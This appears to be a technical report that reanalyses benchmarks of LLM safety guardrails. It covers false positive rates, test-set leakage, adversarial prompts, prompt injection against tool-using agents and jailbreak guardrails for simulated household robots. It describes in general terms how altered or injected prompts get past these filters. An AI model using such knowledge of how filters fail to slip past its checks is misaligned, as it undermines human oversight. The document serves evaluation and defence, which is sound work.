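For Qwen Guard, this gives 1 + 0.8397 − 2 × 0.6894 = 0.461. It flagged 46% of the harmless items. The next table gives the same calculation for all fourteen models, along with the Matthews correlation that the study reports:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
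| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46% | 0.40 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77.3% | 31% | 0.46 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33% | 0.41 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 31% | 0.39 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25% | 0.43 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 24% | 0.43 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 24% | 0.39 |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 36% | 0.24 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 54% | 0.05 |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 22% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 12% | 0.36 |
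| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 11% | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 7% | 0.24 |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 10% | 0.08 |

The Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

A perfect guardrail scores 1, and one whose flags are unrelated to harm scores 0. Nemotron ranks first on this measure and Qwen Guard ranks fifth. Qwen Guard caught about 2,900 more harmful items than Nemotron but also flagged about 5,300 more harmless ones.

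PoliteGuard's position shows the weakness of ranking by recall alone. It flagged 59% of the harmful items and 54% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguishes between them. It still ranks two places above ShieldGemma, which flagged 45% of the harmful items and 12% of the harmless ones.

A filter that blocked every prompt would have topped the study's ranking with 100% recall. Because 54.7% of the items are harmful, its precision would be 54.7% and its F1 would be

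2 × 0.547 × 1 / (0.547 + 1) = 0.707

Eight of the fourteen models have a lower F1 than that. Nemotron has the highest, 0.761, which is only about five points above it. At a labelling cut-off of 0.4, where 79% of the items count as harmful, blocking everything would give an F1 of 0.88 and beat every model in the study.

The derived rates overstate the false alarms that ordinary users would see, because 79% of the "harmless" items score between 0.3 and 0.5 for toxicity. At a cut-off of 0.3, only 7,479 items count as harmless, and the results give a rough idea of how the models treat milder text. The reported recall and precision imply that Qwen Guard flagged about 25% of these items, Nemotron 9% and gpt-oss-safeguard 3%. Borderline items therefore do not fully explain Qwen Guard's high false positive rate, although the milder items are still half-sentences from web pages rather than messages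 to a chatbot.

The study also includes a confusion matrix for each model, and these matrices disagree with the tables for every model except Qwen Guard. The matrices imply false positive rates of 39% for Nemotron and 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, compared with 31% and 7% from the tables. They also put Nemotron's accuracy at 70%, compared with 73% in the tables. The tables are more likely to be right because their precision, accuracy and AUC values all lead to nearly the same false positive rates, but only the raw verdicts could show for certain which is correct.

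### What "controversial" means

Qwen Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, and they deserve credit for publishing the alternative:

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | Precision | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 84.0% | 46% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 0.40 |
| Safe | 46.8% | 7% | 89.1% | 0.613 | 0.44 (derived) |

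Counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as safe drops it from first to tenth in the recall ranking but raises its Matthews correlation. With this setting, it has higher recall and a slightly lower false positive rate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it also beats ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on both measures. The main difference is that it flags less, though the drop to tenth makes it look like a much worse detector.

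The team prefers the stricter mapping because it catches 37 percentage points more of the harmful items, and considers this worth the extra false alarms. But it also raises the false positive rate by 39 points, because Qwen Guard called 37% of the harmful items and 39% of the harmless ones controversial. About 53% of the controversial items were harmful, slightly less than the 54.7% in the benchmark as a whole. On these labels, flagging the controversial items worked no better than flagging the same number at random.

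That result reflects the benchmark's labels as much as the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application using the filter. To find such content, the developers split their training data in two. On each half, they trained one model that tended to answer "unsafe" and another that tended to answer "safe", then ran both on the other half. They labeled an item "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore covers content that a strict policy would flag and a loose one would allow, and a benchmark with many borderline items will contain a lot of it.

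The right mapping depends on the policy behind the test set, as the developers' own F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter model show:

| Test set | Strict: "controversial" is unsafe | Loose: "controversial" is safe |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 |
| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |

Another team also reports higher scores with the loose mapping. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the same model averages 86.8 across languages in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode.

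The developers' headline average of 89.3 over seven sets of English prompts favors their model, because it uses whichever mode scored better on each set. With the mode fixed, the model averages 85.6 in strict mode and 86.2 in loose mode, both below the 87.0 of a competing model in the same table. The fixed averages are the fairer comparison, because a customer has to choose a mode without knowing which messages will arrive.

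### Problems with individual runs

Some of the scores may reflect how the models were run. GuardReasoner is a clear example, because its developers trained it to reason before giving a verdict, but Harsh and colleagues gave it a simplified prompt that asked for one word. They also excluded unreadable outputs from the scores and don't list how many each model produced.

Two published figures imply that about a fifth of GuardReasoner's outputs on harmful items were unreadable. Its recall of 51.1% means that it missed 48.9% of the harmful items for which it gave a readable verdict. A separate table, which divides the misses by all harmful items, gives a miss rate of 39.0%. Both figures can be right only if readable verdicts covered about 80% of the harmful items (39.0 / 48.9). If software let the prompts without readable verdicts through, GuardReasoner's recall would be about 41%, and it could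 rank eleventh instead of tenth. If software blocked them, recall would be about 61%, and it could rank eighth. Its developers' own prompt might produce a different result again.

Because gpt-oss-safeguard has no built-in policy, its 24.9% recall partly reflects the policy prompts the team wrote for each category. If a policy forbids threats against real people, for instance, the model would be correct to pass many of the rude half-sentences that Perspective scored above 0.5. But the wording can't explain all the misses, because the model also missed 17% of StrongREJECT and 19% of HarmBench, whose requests are plainly harmful.

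Qwen Guard also has an odd result on StrongREJECT, where it caught only 84 of 154 prompts and ranked eleventh. Five other models caught all 154, and Qwen Guard itself caught all 103 HarmBench prompts. Harsh and colleagues suggest that StrongREJECT has biases, but they also conclude that model rankings are consistent across sources, which this result contradicts. A fault in the run is at least as plausible, since the Qwen Team reports an F1 of 99.5 in strict mode on SimpleSafetyTests, another set of harmful requests. Reading the outputs for the 70 missed prompts would be a quick way to check.

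### Which findings hold up

The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the overall scores. If the labels were sound and the items independent, the 95% interval around Qwen Guard's recall would extend less than half a percentage point either way. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the labels, the repeated items and how the models were run, and it affects some findings more than others.

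**Recall differs greatly between categories.** This finding is well supported. Kang and colleagues also found high variance across risk categories when they tested nineteen guardrails on different data. The order of difficulty is less certain, because the categories draw on different datasets. Most threats, harassment and profanity items come from RealToxicityPrompts, while all the self-harm items come from BeaverTails. Average recall across the fourteen models was 52% on the harmful items from RealToxicityPrompts and 69% on those from BeaverTails. Threats may have come last partly because the threatening words were in the half of the sentence that the models weren't given.

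The team's explanation for Llama Guard 4's misses is weaker. The model missed 19% of the harms the team calls explicit and 83% of those the team calls implicit, which the team takes as a sign that the model matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. But the 83% seems to be an average over harassment, threats and profanity, and a keyword filter should do well on profanity. A policy that doesn't forbid swearing better explains the misses on profanity.

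The evidence supports the claim that size is a poor guide to choosing between products from different developers, but not the stronger claim that larger models are no better. Harsh and colleagues write of an "inverse correlation" between size and performance, but their correlation is positive, at 0.21. With only fourteen models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, which leaves room for a fairly strong benefit from size. Removing the small hate-speech classifier MetaHateBERT changes the correlation to about −0.1. The study also lists DynaGuard as having 8 billion parameters in one place and 4 billion in another.

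Comparing different sizes of the same model would be a better test, because they share a policy and most of their training. Size seems to help Qwen Guard a little on the developers' seven sets of English prompts, where its average F1 in strict mode is 84.7 with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.6 with 4 billion and 86.2 with 8 billion.

**Specialised classifiers make poor general filters.** This is right for two of the models in the study. MetaHateBERT caught 2 of the 103 HarmBench prompts and only 20% of the items on hate speech, its speciality. PoliteGuard's verdicts were near random, so it is also a poor general filter. Correcting labelling errors would probably not change the conclusion for either model.

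**The study does not establish that Qwen Guard is the best choice.** Qwen Guard's first place depends on counting "controversial" as unsafe and ignoring false positives. Nemotron has a stronger case on this benchmark because it has higher recall and fewer false alarms than WildGuard and MD-Judge. But its lead comes from RealToxicityPrompts, and WildGuard and MD-Judge both caught more of the BeaverTails items. Nemotron's policy also includes profanity, and it caught 85% of the profanity items while WildGuard caught 56%. A customer that doesn't mind swearing would have less reason to prefer Nemotron.

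Harsh and colleagues disclose that all the harmless items come from one dataset, that they tested only prompts and only in English, and that specialised uses may need their own benchmarks. They don't mention that testing only prompts conflicts with labels based on more than the prompt.

Part of that problem is easy to fix. RealToxicityPrompts has separate scores for the two halves of each sentence, so anyone with the models' saved verdicts could relabel the prompts by the first half alone and recalculate every score without running the models again. People would still have to relabel a sample of the items near the cut-off, and the benchmark would need harmless messages from real chatbot users before buyers could use its false positive rates to choose a model.

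## Checking whether scores carry over to new prompts, attacks and agents

A guardrail that scores well on a public test set may do much worse on prompts its developers have never seen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, a larger version of the model that Harsh and colleagues recommended, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

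Young suspects that public test items leaked into the models' training data and argues that buyers should judge guardrails mainly by how well they generalise. The warning about public scores is sound, but the two sets of prompts differ in other ways besides novelty.

### How much of the drop is real

Young's scores are accuracies, so they depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 and 10. A filter that flagged everything would score 61.5% on the public set and 93.1% on the new one, an apparent improvement of 32 points.

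A filter that flags very little has the opposite problem. Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of all the harmful prompts and passed about 97% of the harmless ones. If it had exactly those rates on both sets, its accuracy would be

public: 0.615 × 22% + 0.385 × 97% = 51%

new: 0.931 × 22% + 0.069 × 97% = 27%

Its actual scores were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the mix accounts for nearly all of its 26-point drop.

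Recall is a fairer comparison, and Young's published figures are enough to work it out approximately. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten new harmless prompts:

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public (derived) | Recall, new (derived) | Harmless prompts passed, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% | 91% |
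| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% | 92% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | about 48% | 22–30% | 94% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | about 49% | 19–26% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | about 59% | 47–55% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | 24–32% | 96% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% | 66% |
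| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% | 97% |

Qwen3Guard's recall collapsed, and recall also fell a lot for WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3. But Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so Young's statement that all the models degrade substantially is true of accuracy but not of recall.

A small drop in accuracy doesn't show that a filter is good either, since one that guessed at random would have no drop at all. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be the better choice against unfamiliar attacks, but each failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B is the stronger candidate despite its 38-point drop in accuracy, because it caught a similar share of the new harmful prompts and passed 88% of the harmless ones.

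Granite Guardian 3.2's results also depend on how the scoring treats unreadable outputs. Young reports that the model caught 49.9% of the harmful prompts and let through 12.5%. The other 38% were presumably outputs that the scoring software couldn't read as a verdict. They probably include cases where the model answered the prompt instead of classifying it, which Young found in 11.1% of its responses and 13.6% of Nemotron's. Blocking every prompt without a readable verdict would raise Granite Guardian 3.2's recall to 87.5%, with a false positive rate of about 34%.

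### Leakage, difficulty and policy

Qwen3Guard's recall fell by more than 50 points, far too much to be chance, given that Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points. Leakage could explain the drop. If the developers trained on the public prompts or close copies, the model could recognise those prompts without being able to judge similar ones. Young acknowledges that the results don't prove this.

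The new prompts were also harder. Many of the public ones are openly harmful, while most of the new ones sound like ordinary professional questions. Young wrote them with guardrails in mind and concedes that this may have favoured styles expected to succeed. The best model caught only 25% of the 28 prompts with a business setting.

Public prompts also vary in difficulty. The models' average error rate ranged from 9% to 28% across categories from JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but was 55% and 57% on two public collections of jailbreaks. Being public evidently doesn't by itself make a prompt easy for every guardrail.

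Some apparent misses may be differences of policy. For example, Young labels as harmful a prompt that a company's genuine supplier might ask. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, with a kappa of 0.89, but that doesn't show that each model's own policy forbids such questions.

Young also checked whether scores survive a change in the prompt template. Five models judged all 1,445 prompts under seven templates, six designed for particular guard models and one generic:

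| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Range in points | Points lost on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.8% | 86.8% | 1.0 | 57.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.1% | 82.3% | 1.2 | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.1% | 62.4% | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 54.3% | 61.1% | 6.8 | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 | 38.6 |

Young suggests that stability across templates could roughly indicate how well a model generalises. These results suggest the opposite, because the most stable model's score fell the most on new prompts. A template test is still worth running before comparing models, since ShieldGemma 2B could rank third or last among these five depending on the template.

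### A test that could isolate leakage

In the cleanest design, an evaluator writes 1,000 harmful prompts by a single method, publishes a random half and keeps the other half private. Random assignment makes the halves equally difficult on average. If a guardrail trained a year later catches 90% of the published half and 78% of the private half, publication probably caused the 12-point difference (margin of error about 4.5 points).

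For datasets that are already public, the evaluator can write fresh items that match the old ones in category, length and style. The match will never be perfect, so the evaluator also needs a guardrail whose training ended before the public set appeared. That older guardrail can't have seen either set, and its scores give an estimate of any remaining difference in difficulty. Here are some invented results:

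| | Recall on public items | Recall on fresh items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older guardrail | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Newer guardrail | 91% | 80% | 11 points |

The fresh items seem to be about 2 points harder, which leaves 9 points that leakage could explain. With 400 items in each set, the margin of error on that estimate would be about 8 points, so the evaluator would want more items before concluding that the test items leaked. Matching the style matters because a developer may have trained on many prompts of the same kind without using the test items. If the styles match, that training would help equally on both sets and wouldn't show up as leakage.

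The reason a public score is too high affects what to do next. If test items leaked, fresh items of the same kind will give a fair score. If the new prompts are simply harder, a clean test set won't help because the guardrail itself needs improvement.

### Held-out sets and their upkeep

A held-out set consists of unpublished test items that guardrail developers have never had access to. It protects against leakage only while it stays secret, and every test risks exposing it. When an evaluator tests a hosted guardrail, the vendor receives the items and may store them and train on them. Even a vendor that never sees the items can gradually fit its guardrail to the set by submitting many versions and keeping whichever scores best.

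The school publisher could keep several hundred of its labelled messages for this purpose. It would run downloadable guard models on its own machines and ask hosted vendors to agree in writing not to retain the messages. It would give vendors only overall scores and limit how often they could resubmit. It would replace perhaps a quarter of the messages each year, because pupils' slang changes and some messages will have leaked.

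When replacing items, the publisher should run the same version of a guardrail on the old and new ones. If the guardrail does much better on the old items, they may have leaked, or the new ones may be harder. An older guardrail can help tell these two explanations apart, as in the leakage test.

Keeping a test set private makes its mistakes harder to find. Readers could discover the labelling problems in Harsh and colleagues' comparison because its datasets were public. An evaluator with a private set can reduce this problem by publishing the labelling rules and agreement rates at the start, and the test items once they are no longer in use.

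To protect their own secrets, vendors may refuse to hand over a model for testing. A secure computing environment could solve this by running the test without revealing the model to the evaluator or the test items to the vendor. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments.

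NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, tests models on blind data. It doesn't cover guardrails yet, so a vendor can't cite an AITE result as evidence about a content filter. Developers volunteer their models for testing in an isolated environment, which lowers the risk that test data will end up in training data. The first three tasks involve image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST plans to add more.

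### Why a pass expires

Even a perfectly kept held-out set contains only the attacks that its makers thought of. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, meaning a prompt written to get around the rules. The argument adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

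The proof treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts if there is no limit on their length, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
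3. Suppose that the checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that one, and output the prompt.
4. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store the number n, plus a fixed number of bits for its instructions. When n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

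Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, and concludes that some adversarial prompts will always get through.

The proof does not establish that conclusion. The unprovable statements concern the length of computer programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocked every prompt would also be a finite set of rules that no attack could get past, so the claim has to be about guardrails that let useful prompts through. It also needs an argument linking statements that a checker can't prove to attacks that it can't detect.

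Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. People can express the same harmful request in practically endless ways, and its intent is often ambiguous. Modern models also accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one.

A pass against adversarial prompts therefore applies only to the version of the guardrail tested and the attacks tried. Somebody may find a new attack the day after the test, so evaluators have to keep retesting with new attacks. NIST's announcement recommends continuously searching for such prompts, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

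Once a developer has updated a guardrail by training it to block a particular prompt, that prompt is part of the training data. An evaluator can still use it to check that the fix works, but needs newly discovered prompts to find out whether the guardrail has become harder to bypass.

The argument doesn't show how often a guardrail fails. Its conclusion applies equally to a filter that misses one harmful prompt in a billion and one that misses half of them. A criterion about ordinary traffic still makes sense, since the publisher's 90% recall floor never required the filter to catch everything. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and that new rules make their task harder. The aim is to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

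An adversarial test should report how much effort the attacks took. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, because even a guardrail that rarely misses can fail against a persistent attacker.

A fixed collection of attacks, such as the altered items in GuardSet-X, measures resistance only to attacks its makers already knew. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applied one fixed alteration to 35 harmful instructions and gave them to eleven LLMs acting as guardrails. With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the LLMs. The results for the other three were inconclusive.

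### From content to actions

A guardrail's score on harmful content may also be a poor guide to its performance with agents, which can do damage through requests that contain no harmful content. Ray ran Llama Guard 3 8B on two small test sets. On a curated set of 60 tool calls, it caught 85% of the policy violations, with a false positive rate of 9%. On the other set, taken from the agent benchmark AgentDojo, it caught 54% of 35 instructions that attackers would inject and wrongly flagged 10% of 97 ordinary user tasks.

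The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 70%. Ray's explanation is that Llama Guard's list of harmful content only partly covers what an agent must not do. The test also gave the model only the text of each instruction, so the model couldn't tell whether a request for a bank transfer came from the user or a stranger.

In another experiment, Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice with identical wording, once with the instruction coming from the user and once with it coming from untrusted material that the agent had read. A guardrail that ignored the source of the instruction would score 50% at telling which version was unauthorised. A general-purpose LLM with 3 billion parameters scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%. Evaluators should therefore include the source of each instruction in their test items and check that the guardrail uses it.

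### Counting tasks instead of messages

For a content filter, the natural unit is a message. An agent may make dozens of tool calls to finish one task, and a single missed call can be enough to cause harm. If a guardrail misses each harmful call with probability β, and a task contains H harmful calls, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H

assuming that the errors are independent. With a 5% miss rate and 20 harmful calls, this is 64%. If only about one call in ten is harmful, the probability falls to 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.05)^20, or roughly 10%.

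False alarms build up the same way. The publisher's 2% ceiling may be tolerable for single messages, but a guardrail that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls would interrupt a third of harmless 20-call tasks. To interrupt only 2% of those tasks, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% per call.

Some harm isn't visible in any single call. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. A test with one label per call may have no sensible label for the first two steps.

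The timing of a flag also matters, because a warning is too late once the agent has published the file. Lin and colleagues report that their own guardrail, DreamGuard, intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long tasks. A guardrail that halted every task at the first step would score 100% on this measure, so evaluations also need to measure usefulness. In a separate test with live agents, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.92% and preserved 90.38% of task utility.

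Live tests are necessary because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a guardrail and get identical scores from one. No test on recorded calls could distinguish them, but after a block, one stops safely and the other tries a different harmful action.

Ray also ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks under attack, once without a guardrail and once with each of two LLMs checking every tool call:

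| | No guardrail | 7-billion-parameter checker | 3-billion-parameter checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The smaller checker stopped most of the attacks by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The two checkers also used different thresholds, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of model size. In the 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, yet the smaller checker blocked 85% of the calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%.

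Blocking sometimes helped an attack succeed. In a further run of 389 tasks, 5 attacks succeeded only with the smaller checker, while 34 succeeded only without it. Evaluators can detect such cases by running the same tasks with and without the guardrail and comparing the results task by task.

### A benchmark for household robots

Agents that control robots can cause physical harm. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails in twelve configurations on simulated household robots. They used 300 unsafe instructions, each under five kinds of attack, and 300 safe ones. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, planning the robot's actions. All four guardrails in it read text only:

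| Guardrail | Unsafe tasks that ended in harm | Safe tasks interrupted | Safe tasks completed | Running time compared with no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | None | 64.77% | 1.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the plan | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard, checking the plan | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% | About 1 |
| AgentSpec, checking each action | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% | 1.03 |
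| RoboSafe, checking each action | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it barely distinguished safe tasks from unsafe ones, intervening in about 93% of the unsafe tasks and 91% of the safe ones. AgentSpec left the robot almost as useful as before but prevented only about a quarter of the harm.

The averages hide large differences between attacks. When EMBGuard checked the text of the user's instruction instead of the robot's plan, it missed 7.7% of the unsafe instructions under one attack and 64.7% under another, so testing only the first attack would have made it look far more reliable than it was under the second.

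When Llama Guard and EMBGuard were given the robot's camera image as well as the text, they missed more unsafe tasks but also interrupted fewer safe ones. With the image, Llama Guard checking the plan missed 66% of unsafe tasks, up from 44%, and interrupted 12% of safe tasks, down from 22%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmless household scene dilutes the warning signs in the text. But the image may simply have made the models less likely to flag any task, so a fair comparison would need thresholds at which both versions interrupt the same share of safe tasks.

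Tests should measure harm as well as detection, as a result for the guardrail RoboGuard shows. It intervened in only 18% of the unsafe tasks, yet the share that ended in harm fell by 24 percentage points. Even if every intervention had prevented harm, interventions could account for only 18 of those points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's ability to make the robot replan, but replanning is itself an intervention. Something else must have changed between the runs with and without RoboGuard. Repeating the run without a guardrail would show how much the harm rate varies by itself.

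Running times need similar care, because a task that the guardrail blocks ends early and brings the average down. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured the time each guardrail spent on its checks during safe tasks. AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time, and the versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per task. RoboSafe, which consults an LLM before every action, took 22.81 seconds.

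## Measuring performance in deployment

A guardrail can keep the recall and false positive rate it had in testing and still be wrong about most of what it flags in service. Suppose a chatbot receives a million messages a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. A guardrail with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is

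900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3%

For half of its flags to be right, the guardrail could raise only 900 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

A benchmark that is half harmful hides the difference between those two rates. With 1,000 harmless items, they amount to ten false alarms and one, and F1 is 0.94 in one case and 0.95 in the other. The gap opens only as harmful messages become rarer (recall is 90% throughout):

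| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.09% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 91.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 50.0% |

The false positive rates derived earlier for fourteen guard models range from 7% to 54%. Borderline test items inflate these rates, but even the lowest would have to fall nearly eightyfold to reach 0.09%.

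Low precision is sometimes acceptable. Suppose 10 of the school publisher's 10,000 daily messages break the violence rules. A filter that just meets the publisher's limits would flag 9 of them, along with about 200 harmless messages. Staff might be willing to read about 23 flagged messages to find each violation, but pupils would probably mind more if the filter blocked all 23.

### Estimating errors in live traffic

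Live messages arrive without labels, so reviewers have to label a sample. False positives are easy to measure because they are all among the flagged messages. Suppose reviewers read 400 of the day's 10,890 flagged messages and find 33 harmful ones. The estimated precision is 8.3%, with a 95% interval of 5.9% to 11.4%. The false positive rate is then between 0.97% and 1.03%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The number of harmful messages caught is much less certain, between 650 and 1,240.

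Misses are harder to find. The guardrail passed 989,110 messages, of which 100 were harmful, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 of them to find one. A weighted random sample makes the search cheaper. The operator reviews suspicious messages at a higher rate than the rest, then corrects for the difference:

estimated misses = Σ 1 / pᵢ, summed over the harmful messages found

where pᵢ is the probability that the sample would include message i.

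Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores, and reviewers read 2,000 of those and 2,000 of the other 979,110. They should find about 16 misses in the high-scoring group. Each reviewed message there represents five, so they would correctly estimate 80 misses in that group. In the other group, each reviewed message represents about 490, and the reviewers will most likely find none of the 20 misses. They would then estimate recall at 900 / 980, or 92%, close to the true 90%.

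That estimate is less certain than it looks. If the reviewers had found one miss in the low-scoring group, the estimated total number of misses would rise to about 570 and the estimated recall would drop to 61%. Even finding none in 2,000 messages is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of 0.15% in that group, which would mean nearly 1,500 more misses and a recall of only 37%. An operator should therefore report the upper limit on misses as well as the best guess. Using a second model to choose suspicious messages also helps, since the guardrail's own scores are a poor guide to its confident mistakes.

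To bring that upper limit down to 100, reviewers would have to read about 29,000 low-scoring messages without finding a miss. Few teams can do that by hand. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that combines this kind of sampling with LLM labelling and produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. Because harmful messages are rare, even a small LLM error rate can distort the estimate. If the LLM wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless messages as harmful, it will report about 29 false misses in a sample of 29,000, which would add nearly 1,000 to the estimated total. People can easily recheck the few messages it flags.

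User appeals and incident reports can help evaluators discover kinds of error, but not estimate how often they occur. Users appeal only if they know that the guardrail intervened and care enough to complain, and some people with harmful requests appeal too. Incident reports cover only the misses that led to visible harm. A prominent complaint is even weaker evidence. For example, Fortune (2026) quotes the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model "a little too trigger-happy for launch". This suggests a false positive problem, but it doesn't show how often false positives occurred.

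Measuring guardrail performance in deployment requires permission to keep and read messages. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began retaining all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to help it find false positives. Some customers object to this. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company is introducing a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer.

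### Predicting which decisions are wrong

When people aren't allowed to read the traffic, another model might still be able to judge the guardrail's decisions. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this at Microsoft on 13 public datasets and three guard models. The most successful approach gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a message, the guardrail's verdict and ten labelled examples, and asked it to judge whether the verdict was correct. The examples always came from datasets other than the one being tested, which simulates the move to unfamiliar traffic.

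The simplest alternative is to assume that the guardrail is always right, which is correct as often as the guardrail is. GPT-5.4 did better on average:

| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Accuracy of the best GPT-5.4 predictor | Datasets on which the predictor helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

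Judging whether a yes-or-no verdict is correct means classifying the message again, so these results may mainly show that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than the guardrails. That is still useful if GPT-5.4 is too slow or expensive to check every message before the chatbot replies.

The gains would shrink in a service where errors are rare. Granite Guardian was wrong on 42% of the test items. The predictor's average precision and recall imply that it also flagged roughly 17% of the correct decisions as wrong. In the million-message example, only 1% of decisions are wrong, so the same predictor would identify about 7,000 errors and wrongly flag about 170,000 correct decisions. It could help choose which messages people review first, but the number of decisions it flagged would be far higher than the actual number of errors.

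Faulkner and colleagues also used predictors to discard the least trustworthy decisions. With the best predictors, they had to discard between 48% and 62.5% of all decisions to reduce the error rate among the rest to 15%. A stricter privacy setting, in which the predictor receives only a noisy numerical representation of each message, changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points.

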